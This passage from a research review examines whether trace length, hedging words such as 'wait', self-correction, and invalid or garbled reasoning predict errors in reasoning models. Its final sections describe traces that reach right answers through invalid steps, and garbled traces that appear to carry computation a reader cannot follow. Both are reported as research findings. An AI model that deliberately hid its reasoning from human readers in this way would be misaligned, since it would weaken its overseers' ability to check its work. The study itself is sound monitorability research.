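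Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

Apart from terms that keep each update small, training maximises

J = (1 ÷ G) · Σᵢ (1 ÷ |oᵢ|) · Σₜ Aᵢ · ρᵢₜ

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token t divided by the earlier model's. The update makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by |oᵢ| makes each token's weight in the update proportional to Aᵢ ÷ |oᵢ|, so the weight shrinks as the response gets longer.

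Suppose two of four responses are right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.002 in a 500-token wrong answer and −0.0002 in a 5,000-token one, so training discourages the tokens of the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, the same division favours the short ones. Over many updates, this could produce short right answers and long wrong ones.

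*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and suggested that it contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's responses. The paper also found the same division by length in several open-source versions of PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. If this account is right, training only on wrong answers should encourage longer outputs and training only on right answers should favour shorter ones, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones.

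Devic and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH problems to test whether the bias accounts for the signal. They trained one with GRPO and the other with Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that doesn't divide by response length. After 192 training steps, the average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the signal was no weaker without the length bias. The AUROC of verbalized confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with Dr. GRPO.

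The two algorithms produced different distributions of length. On TriviaQA, the GRPO model's wrong answers averaged 2,846 characters and its right ones 795, but the medians were 836 and 631. A minority of extremely long wrong answers must account for most of the gap between the averages. The Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers averaged 1,314 characters and its right ones 1,003, with medians of 1,093 and 921. A few extremely long answers affect AUROC much less than they affect an average.

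This experiment shows that a weak signal can arise without GRPO's bias, but it is weaker evidence about the stronger signals in the main study. An AUROC of 0.591 is not far above chance, and TriviaQA alone accounts for almost half of the improvement with Dr. GRPO. All six reasoning models in the main study learned directly or indirectly from R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, so they may have inherited the bias. Skywork-OR1's developers removed the division by length from their own reinforcement learning, but Devic and colleagues acknowledge that they started from a model that had already imitated R1.

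### Question difficulty

The remaining explanation is question difficulty, which can produce a high pooled score by itself. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 500 tokens each and gets 95 right, and answers 100 hard questions in 5,000 tokens each and gets 40 right. The 65 wrong answers and 135 right ones form 8,775 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

In 60 × 95 = 5,700 pairs, the wrong answer is to a hard question and the right one is to an easy question, so the wrong trace is longer. In 5 × 40 = 200 pairs, the reverse is true. The other 2,875 pairs compare answers from the same group, where all traces have the same length and each tie counts as half:

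AUROC = (5,700 + ½ · 2,875) ÷ 8,775 = 0.81

Within either group, length scores exactly 0.5, so it wouldn't help someone who already knew which questions were hard. It would help someone who couldn't tell the easy questions from the hard ones, because short answers are right 95% of the time and long ones 40%.

Devic and colleagues tested whether length still predicts errors among questions of similar difficulty. OpenThinker2 answered 10,000 questions from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset with difficulty levels based on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and got 86.3% right. Length predicted errors better than chance at every level. Traces for right answers also grew longer as the level rose, so length partly reflected difficulty.

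Like the MATH-500 levels, GPT-4o's ratings only partly control for difficulty. If GPT-4o had put all 200 questions from the invented example in one level, length would still score 0.81 within that level, even though difficulty fully explained the result. The ratings may also miss what makes a question hard for OpenThinker2. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty might track length more closely.

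Comparing repeated attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small R1-Distill models answered each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others, its wrong responses were longer than its right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5B model and 5,910 for the 7B model. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't fully explain why wrong traces are longer.

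### Attempts that follow the same plan

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* compares pairs of attempts that share a plan as well as a question. Both attempts in a pair come from the same model, but one uses at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. A language model checked that the plans matched, using traces with the numbers masked. The study tested 25 models on MATH-500 and about half of them on GSM8K.

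Before this pairing, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 for Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, so longer traces were less often right. With the plan held fixed, the relationship fell to about zero. Across 13 reasoning models outside the R1-Distill family, the longer attempt was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500. When Claude Opus 4.8 was used to match the plans instead, the estimate was 0.7 points.

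R1-Distill was an exception. Its longer attempts were 1.9 points more accurate on MATH-500, although other models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no such benefit. A language model also labeled the extra text in each longer attempt without seeing which attempt was right. Elaboration and restatement made no difference to whether the longer attempt was the correct one. For R1-Distill, text that checked the work or tested an answer was more common when the longer attempt was correct.

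These results and those of Devic and colleagues can both be true. Devic and colleagues tested whether seeing a trace's length helps someone predict an error, while the same-plan experiment tested whether extra length makes a difference once the question and the plan are fixed. If a poor plan causes both long traces and wrong answers, length will predict errors in the first study and make little difference in the second. Training a model to express the same plan in fewer words would then shorten its traces without making its answers more accurate, and could make length less useful as a warning.

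Holding the plan fixed also excludes much of what might make length informative. Abandoned approaches make traces longer and tend to accompany errors, but a trace that switches approach is unlikely to match one that doesn't. The near-zero result therefore applies only to extra words within a plan. Some of the fall from −0.252 may also come from removing differences in difficulty, since each pair shares a question as well as a plan. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because −0.252 is a correlation and the later figures are differences in accuracy.

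### Where the warning fails

Length tends to be least useful where accuracy is low and a warning would be most valuable. With the prompt that asks for a number, the four 32B reasoning models answer 39% to 46% of questions correctly on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and length has an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.60. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they answer 88% to 90% correctly, and length has an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82. Across all ten datasets, the correlation between accuracy and the AUROC of length ranges from 0.63 to 0.74 for the three reasoning models that Devic and colleagues plot. Verbalized confidence also weakens as accuracy falls, and Devic and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar decline for hedging words.

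Lucky guesses limit how well any signal can score on multiple-choice questions, because they produce right answers that look like wrong ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* gives a formula for the best possible score. For example, a model that gets 71% right on questions with two options, roughly the accuracy on the census questions, might know 42 answers in every 100 and guess the other 58, getting about 29 of those right. Even a signal that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would score only 0.80, since it couldn't distinguish the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Length scored between 0.56 and 0.69 on the census questions with the numeric prompt, which is less poor compared with 0.80 than with a perfect score of 1.

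Devic and colleagues also warn that their findings may depend on Qwen, since all their models derive from it. The later paper *U-Space* makes this less likely, because length scored similarly for all three of the models it tested, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Mistral's Magistral.

However, the direction of the signal can change with the task. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, most models scored slightly better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score, which rewards finding true causal relationships and penalises false ones, rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest. The effect was small, and the correlation was statistically significant for only two models. Longer traces may have scored better because finding every relationship in a text takes more writing than reaching a single answer.

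Even where longer traces indicate more errors, a length cut-off chosen for one model may not suit another, as the MATH-500 results for R1 and Qwen3 suggest. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found a related problem with a scoring rule that combined length with five other signals. When fitted to Gemma-3, the rule still ranked answers from Olmo-3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, fairly well, but its estimates of the probability that each answer was correct were off by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a rule fitted to Olmo-3.

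Changing the benchmark can also weaken the signal. For all eight models in that paper, length scored 0.079 to 0.220 lower on four other benchmarks than on MATH-500. Two of those benchmarks are multiple choice, so answer format may account for much of the drop. Someone who wants to use a length cut-off would therefore need to test it on the model and kind of question they plan to use it for, with answers they can check.

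## Do phrases such as "wait" show that errors are being caught?

The words "Wait, now I'm confused" can come just before a model catches an error, or accompany confusion that the model never resolves. They appear in two traces by Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In one, the model has to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. It gets −50 by pairing the terms one way and −51 by pairing them another. It then recounts the terms, finds the slip in the second method and correctly answers −50. In the other trace, a figure skater facing north spins 2,250 degrees to her right, which leaves her facing east. The model wavers between east and west and answers incorrectly.

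Both traces appear in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), which measures how habits in a trace relate to correctness and whether reasoning training makes the useful ones more common. The study covers 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight are reasoning models, and the other seven, mostly ordinary instruction-tuned models, serve as a comparison. The models produced 15,282 traces on six benchmarks, 8,282 of them on the three text benchmarks (logic puzzles, MATH-500 and the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro) and the rest on three that include images. GPT-4o then labelled which of nine behaviours each trace contained.

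### Behavioral Lift

To relate a behaviour *b* to correctness, Nyandwi and colleagues define its Behavioral Lift as

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

For example, text traces that express doubt are right 51.4% of the time and those that don't are right 65.3% of the time, so doubt has a Lift of −13.9 percentage points. Lift doesn't show that a behaviour causes right or wrong answers, and the comparison pools questions of very different difficulty. To control for difficulty, the researchers also had the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. For each problem where a behaviour appeared in some traces but not others, they calculated the difference in accuracy between traces with and without it, then averaged the differences. The last two columns of the table give these averages, and all figures are in percentage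 points.

| Behaviour | Lift, text | Lift, images | Same question, reasoning | Same question, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right domain knowledge | +80.3 | +53.7 | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Confidence matches strength of reasoning | +79.6 | +72.2 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Recognises missing information | +52.7 | +62.0 | +18.7 | +15.8 |
| Tracks its goals | +52.5 | +30.6 | +40.5 | +43.4 |
| Cites evidence from the question | +49.1 | +34.9 | +29.9 | +26.8 |
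| Plans | +26.3 | +6.6 | +12.0 | +13.8 |
| Corrects itself | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Tests alternatives | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Reasoning models correct themselves, test alternatives and express doubt far more often than the comparison models. They express doubt three to seven times as often, in 25% to 85% of traces depending on the benchmark, against 4% to 28% for the comparison models. In the text traces, these three behaviours have the lowest Lift. The other six behaviours, including those with the highest Lift, are about as common in both kinds of model on most text benchmarks. The greater length of reasoning traces doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers sorted the text traces into five groups by length, reasoning models showed more of all three behaviours in every group except the shortest.

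Models can also express doubt before reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI publishes early versions of its OLMo-3 models that have only gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The version trained for reasoning expressed doubt in 33.1% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. A model can evidently learn to write "maybe" from examples, as it learns other features of style.

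Combining results from reasoning models and other models understates the link between doubt and error. On the image benchmarks, the Lift for doubt is −30.2 in the reasoning models and −24.8 in the others, but −16.1 when the two groups are combined. This is because reasoning models express doubt more often and are also more accurate on all three of those benchmarks.

### Doubt and well-founded confidence

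The second row of the table, on what Nyandwi and colleagues call confidence calibration, looks like the most useful finding for anyone reading a trace. A model is well calibrated if it sounds sure when its reasoning is strong and unsure when its reasoning is weak. It can express doubt and still be badly calibrated, for example by writing "maybe" after every correct sum when nothing in the sums justifies the doubt. A model that sounds unsure while two methods disagree, and sure once it has found the mistake, is well calibrated.

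Anyone can spot "maybe" without following the argument. But calibration isn't a surface feature, because a reader has to judge the reasoning to decide whether the model's confidence is justified.

Text traces with the calibration label are right 99.6% of the time, against 20.0% for those without it. But GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it assigned the labels. It gave the label to 84.7% of right answers and 0.6% of wrong ones, or about 18 of some 3,150. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the label's definition, because a model that reasons weakly and admits it is well calibrated even when its answer is wrong, and 30.8% of the wrong traces expressed doubt. This suggests that GPT-4o rarely judged a model's confidence appropriate once it knew the answer was wrong.

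A comparison with stated confidence supports the same conclusion. For a label that is either present or absent, AUROC is ½ plus half the difference between its frequency in right answers and in wrong ones, which gives the calibration label 0.92 as a sign of a right answer. When Devic and colleagues used the confidence that reasoning models state themselves, with no judge involved, the average AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.73. The models and questions differ, and stated confidence is not the same as calibration, but we would expect a gap this large if knowledge of the answer had shaped the label.

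None of the checks in the main text or the appendices hides the answer from the judge. Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three other language models and checked 120 traces by hand, with good agreement on calibration. Agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, but judges who all know the answer can share a bias. Randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels left the ranking of behaviours almost unchanged, which rules out random error as an explanation but not a systematic bias towards right answers. The same-question comparison also has this weakness, because its labels were made in the same way.

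Two other checks show that the label reflects more than correctness. GPT-4o gave it to only 3.4% of text traces that reached a right answer through bad reasoning, compared with 95.9% of those with sound reasoning. Among right answers alone, simple classifiers trained to predict the label from Qwen3-4B's internal activations scored 0.77 for the reasoning version and 0.89 for the instruction-tuned one. The label seems to mean roughly "right answer, reached by good reasoning". That is sensible to measure, but it can't show how well a reader without the answer could use a model's confidence to predict errors.

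The closest thing to an independent test is a preliminary experiment that measured how prompts affected the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. One prompt told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant domain knowledge and recognise missing information. Compared with no such instruction, this prompt raised accuracy by 5.8 points on MATH-500 and 3.6 on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, while a gain of 0.7 on GPQA was not statistically significant. Another prompt told the model to express doubt at every step. It lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on MATH-500 and 12.1 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, while a drop of 3.5 on GPQA was not statistically significant.

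This is decent evidence that telling a model to doubt everything is harmful. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because the first prompt encouraged three behaviours at once and raised the frequency of the calibration label by less than five points on each benchmark. On GPQA, the prompt for constant doubt raised that frequency from 15.6% to 23.3% while accuracy fell. That makes sense if doubt is often appropriate on questions that are hard for a small model, and it shows that better calibration doesn't always come with higher accuracy.

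### Correcting a mistake

Self-correction is closer to what people hope "wait" means. Its Lift in text is modest, at +12.4 points, but it rises to +26.7 in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B when all the traces answer the same question. This is probably because hard questions give a model more mistakes to correct and also lower its accuracy, which hides part of the benefit when questions are pooled. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that traces with a larger share of review are less often right, since a model can review its work at length without revising anything.

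Nyandwi and colleagues argue that self-correction matters most after something has gone wrong. They measure this with the Recovery Rate:

Recovery = P(correct | at least one failure in the trace)

GPT-4o checked each trace for seven kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference or a misreading of the question. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with a failure, compared with 17.8% for the other models. They also recovered more often on MMLU-Pro (16.8% against 6.3%) and on visual puzzles (23.0% against 8.4%). On the logic benchmark LogiQA2, the other models recovered more often (24.5% against 11.1%) and were more accurate overall. Among traces with a failure, those in which the model corrected itself were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer.

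The Recovery Rate can overstate how often models correct their errors. One of the seven failures is a lucky guess, defined as a right answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery even if the model repaired nothing. On MATH-500, the reasoning models were right 81.4% of the time overall and 96% to 99% of the time when the judge found no failure. Together with the 40.8% Recovery Rate, these figures imply that recoveries made up 11% to 12% of all traces. Lucky guesses made up 7.9% of all traces, or roughly two-thirds of the recoveries.

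Counting lucky guesses as recoveries may also inflate the 39-point figure, because it strengthens the link between recovery and self-correction. GPT-4o found self-correction in 46.2% of the lucky guesses in text but in only 18.2% of wrong answers. Some lucky guesses may contain real repairs that the judge found too messy to call sound, but the labels don't separate these from accidents.

The benefit of self-correction also seems to shrink in larger models. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, the Lift from self-correction fell from +30.0 points for Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion parameters to +5.9 for those with 32 billion. Self-correction became less informative but remained common, appearing in 61.3% of the largest reasoning model's traces.

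### What happens after the first answer

Reflection is easiest to test when a model keeps going after producing an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line that gave a possible final answer and treated everything after the first such line as reflection. Human checkers accepted about 94% of the 426 extracted answers they examined.

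Models kept the same answer or stayed correct in more than 90% of steps from one candidate answer to the next, and usually corrected a wrong answer in less than 2%. Averaged over the five problem sets, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first ones. R1's updated version, for example, went from 89.1% to 90.6%. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, although the averages in their appendix imply 15% to 41%.

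These figures show that reflection rarely changes the answer, partly because the first answer is usually right. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% at its first answer to 97.4% at its final one. That net gain of 5.2 points is equivalent to correcting two-thirds of the wrong first answers. The extractor's mistakes may exaggerate the gain, since a misread first answer would look like an error that the model later fixed. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, 18.3% of first answers were wrong and the net gain was 0.4 points. This model's results suggest that checking a finished answer can help on easy problems but does very little on hard ones.

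The text after the first candidate answer does have some value. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at that answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. With a rule that allowed more reflection on selected questions, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and token use by 24.5%.

The study leaves out corrections that a model makes before its first answer, such as an arithmetic slip fixed two lines later. Many corrections probably happen at this stage. In a sample of reasoning traces, Nyandwi and colleagues found that the first self-correction came about a third of the way through on average, and before the answer 99% of the time. A "wait" after a complete answer most likely introduces a confirmation, but the first-answer results don't show how often a "wait" in the middle of a derivation leads to a repair.

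Kang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to correct themselves from examples. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces that stopped after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. In another experiment, they varied the share of training problems whose example trace included a successful correction, from none to all. Raising the share did not make the models better at turning a wrong answer into a right one. Reflective examples can therefore make a model more accurate without making its reflection more effective, which could explain why reasoning models write "wait" often and score well.

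### Removing the words

If a model needs "wait" to catch its errors, blocking the word should make it less accurate. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) tests this on two R1-Distill models, either by telling the model to avoid a list of words or by setting the probability of completing those words to zero. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively", but also "I", "we", "let" and "using", so the experiment tests a whole conversational style. The table shows how often a single attempt was right.

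| Model and benchmark | No suppression | Told to avoid words | Words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 87.7% | 89.5% |

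Accuracy rose in eight of the sixteen comparisons and fell in the other eight. A few changes were negligible, such as the 1.5B model's 0.4-point drop on GSM8K when told to avoid the words. Blocking the words raised both models' accuracy on the two general benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, and lowered it on GSM8K's school arithmetic. The AIME results are less certain because they come from only 30 problems.

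Yu and colleagues report more favourable results, in which suppressing the words often improves performance. They rely partly on a more generous measure, the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. With 16 attempts, blocking the words raised the 7B model's score on AIME from 48.1% to 58.8%. This shows that the model can still find right answers without the words, but the result is less relevant to someone who gets one answer and can't check it.

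Even the single-attempt gains are hard to interpret, because the researchers capped responses at 4,096 tokens. In the first-answer study, the same 7B model needed 7,259 tokens on average to reach its first candidate answer on AIME 2024, and its final accuracy was 52.1%, against 21.6% here. Many of the unsuppressed traces must have reached the limit before finishing. If suppression made traces shorter, it could have raised accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

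To check that the effect was specific to reflective language, Yu and colleagues also suppressed other words, chosen either at random or to match how often the reflective ones appear. In every comparison, accuracy was lower with these other words suppressed than with the reflective words suppressed. But the random list contains "first", "total", "value" and "result", which a model may need to state a solution clearly. The difference in accuracy may be due as much to those words being useful as to "wait" being dispensable.

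The models often kept checking their work when words such as "wait" were blocked. One wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread a GSM8K problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. According to a language model's classification of the responses, blocking the words left most of the 7B model's reflection on GSM8K in place, whereas instructing it to avoid them turned many reflective responses into ones with no checking. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the instruction and by 1.7 points with blocking. This is consistent with the idea that checking, rather than the vocabulary, improves accuracy, but the instruction also changed the style of the whole response, which may have contributed to the larger drop.

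Training can also discourage reflective words. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward right answers, but gave a smaller reward when the trace was long or contained many reflective words. Average trace length fell by 53.1% for the 1.5B R1-Distill model and 35.0% for the 7B one, while accuracy rose by 5.8 and 2.7 points. We can't attribute these gains to the loss of reflective words, because the training also rewarded correctness and penalised length. But much of the reflection was evidently unnecessary to reach the right answer.

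### Why "maybe" can predict errors across questions but not within one

Outside these experiments, a reader sees only finished traces. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of such traces indicates a correct answer, using DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models were right about 70% of the time on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and about 9% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

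The researchers measured hedging as the share of sentences with at least one expression from a fixed list, such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". More hedging was associated with lower accuracy, but the correlations were small. On Omni-MATH they were −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam they were −0.10 for R1 and −0.04 for Claude, the last of which was not statistically significant. The list omits "maybe" and "wait" and includes words like "would" and "should" that often express no doubt, so a better list might have produced stronger correlations.

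Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also searched the models' vocabulary more widely and found lower accuracy in traces that contained "guess", "stuck", "hard" or "probably". Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy for both models on both benchmarks, which they attribute to chance. They conclude that signs of uncertainty are more informative about accuracy than signs of confidence. Length may contribute to this imbalance, since a long trace is more likely to contain any given word, and on Omni-MATH accuracy fell by 6.2 points for R1 and 3 points for Claude with every additional 1,000 words. On Humanity's Last Exam, length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

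Emotional tone was an even weaker signal. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the most positive and most negative moments in each trace and noted which came first. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone stayed steady or became slightly more positive, but on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy did not visibly vary with tone. Claude's traces tended to become more positive and R1's slightly more negative, so a reader who trusted a positive trace would partly be responding to which model wrote it.

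All these comparisons use traces from different questions, and harder questions lead to more hedging. The typical trace hedged in about 10% of its sentences on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* also reports that the two R1-Distill models used "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" more times on harder mathematics benchmarks than on easier ones. On AIME problems, wrong answers contained more of these words than right ones.

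Question difficulty alone could produce this whole pattern, as it could for length. If a model writes "maybe" mostly on hard questions, traces containing the word will be wrong more often overall, even if traces with and without it are equally accurate on any given question.

Actual results for reasoning models look much like this. When Devic and colleagues pooled many questions, counts of forking tokens, or of "maybe" alone, predicted errors about as well as length did. Among traces for the same MATH-500 problem, those in which the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B expressed doubt were 0.6 points more accurate than the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +3.4. Counting "maybe" can therefore help identify questions that a model is likely to get wrong, yet be of little use for choosing among its answers to the same question.

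The two measurements also differ in what they count. Nyandwi and colleagues recorded only whether a trace expressed doubt, so a trace with one "maybe" and a trace with fifty got the same label. A raw count could still predict errors within a question, though perhaps only because it reflects trace length, as the hedging count did for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

Doubt was more informative in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Among traces for the same question, those that expressed doubt were 9.4 points less accurate (interval 2.8 to 16.8). Instruction-tuned models rarely express doubt, so when one does, something may well have gone wrong. A reasoning model also writes "maybe" on problems it solves easily, so the word is a weaker sign of an error.

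## Can a fluent trace be invalid and a garbled one lead to a right answer?

On ordinary traces, it is hard to test whether a trace that reads like a careful derivation is sound, or whether a model can reach a right answer through nonsense, because someone has to judge every step. Puduppully and colleagues could use a program to judge the steps because their school math problems come from iGSM, a generator that records how the quantities in each problem depend on one another.

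### Checking every step by program

In one problem, every manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), every salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and every manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. That makes 21 + 18 = 39 organs per manatee, or 16 modulo 23, and 21 × 16 = 336 organs per marsh, or 14 modulo 23. The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which don't affect the answer.

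A valid trace has to pass four checks. It must define every quantity before using it, calculate each one from exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, get the arithmetic right, and end with the quantity in the question. Suppose a trace finds the organs per manatee by adding 18 to the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands. Both numbers are 21, so the answer is still 14, but the trace fails the second check. The checks cover which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them, so a trace that multiplies the wrong pairs can still pass.

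Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. On new problems with 15 operations, the main model got 98.8% right, and only 0.5% of its right answers had invalid traces. With 20 operations, it got 83.3% right, and 7.5% of its right answers had invalid traces. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, it got 58.0% right, and the invalid share rose to 31.6%.

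At that level, 750 right answers had invalid traces. In 366 of these traces, the program could detect the fault from the trace alone, usually because it couldn't parse a step, such as one with an undefined symbol. The arithmetic in the other 384 was correct, and the program found their faults only by comparing them with the problem.

In almost all of those 384 traces, a step used the wrong quantity but the final answer was still correct by chance. In 234 cases the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM, where a quantity can take only 23 values and about 15% of answers are zero. An error in ordinary mathematics would probably make the answer wrong more often, so 31.6% is a poor guide to other tasks.

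The models are also tiny next to frontier systems and were trained only on these puzzles. Puduppully and colleagues consider direct extrapolation to frontier systems unwarranted. Within iGSM, though, the result is fairly stable. Across three training runs, the invalid share at the hardest level stayed between 29% and 32%, although accuracy ranged from 47% to 59%. Since every training trace was valid, the models came to reach right answers through invalid traces without any incentive to produce misleading text.

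### Swapped and scrambled traces

To test whether a trace must relate to its problem, Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on examples that combined a problem and its right answer with the trace of an unrelated problem. When asked how many bones a shark has, one of these models produced a trace about canned peas and canned broth that arrived at zero, then gave the correct answer, 11.

Models trained this way answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations correctly, without ever writing a valid trace. However, a model trained to answer with no trace got 87.6%, so the irrelevant text didn't help and may have hurt. Most of the test problems were also short. The swapped-trace model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% with fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15%. The network can evidently solve short problems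 internally, whatever it writes, but not long ones.

To test whether text can help a model even when nobody can read it, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace and left the rest intact. The models learned to write a scrambled opening followed by normal sentences, so none of their traces passed the checker. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

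| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

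The 10% result is less surprising given that most of the trace is still readable and the checker rejects the whole trace because of its opening. The 30% result is more informative. At 15 operations, these models were right three times as often as the model with no trace, even though the early part of the calculation was unreadable. In one correct answer, two of the readable steps used the correct values, 13 and 22, for quantities that the model had calculated only in the scrambled opening, if anywhere. In another trace, the model used 5 where it needed 19, and the mistake carried through to the answer. The scrambled text seems to have stored intermediate results that later steps relied on. However, scrambling the whole trace made the model less accurate than having no trace.

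### Illegible traces in large models

Some large models write garbled text even though nobody scrambled their training data. In 2025, 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, answered difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond. R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters all produced some traces that a reader could not follow, while the six Claude models did not. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from which DeepSeek developed R1, almost never did, which suggests that reinforcement learning causes the problem.

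These traces usually start clearly and deteriorate. On a question about a benzene compound, R1 began in plain sentences, later inserted the name "Sibelius" into a remark about the benzene ring, and finished with a jumble of unrelated words that contained its answer, 2. The models always returned to legible text for the final response, so someone who reads only the response would not see the garbling.

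The garbled passages appear to help QwQ answer correctly. When its traces were cut off where they became illegible and it had to answer from the readable part alone, it gave 36% more wrong answers. Yet when QwQ answered each question 100 times, its legible traces were about as likely to lead to a right answer as its illegible ones. The correlation between legibility and correctness within a question averaged 0.06, and was positive for some questions and negative for others.

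Both results can hold because they make different comparisons. Suppose QwQ gets a question right 60% of the time, whether it writes the last third of its trace in plain English or in garbled text. Legibility and correctness are then uncorrelated. Cutting off the last third would still leave the reasoning unfinished, and accuracy might fall to 45%. Garbled text can therefore be as useful as readable text without being more useful. If the garbling were an efficient private code, we would expect illegible traces to be right more often, and they weren't.

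It is less clear what the garbled text contributes. The test cut everything after the first illegible passage, including any readable text, and did not compare this with cutting an equal length from a readable trace. Readable fragments within the garbled text may carry the reasoning, or the extra tokens may simply give the network more passes in which to compute. Puduppully and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models that wrote meaningless filler in place of reasoning lost little accuracy on a task that splits into parallel parts.

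Traces were also less legible on harder questions, even after adjusting for their length. Illegibility, like expressions of doubt, may therefore help identify hard questions but not help choose among answers to the same question.

### A polished proof with a missing case

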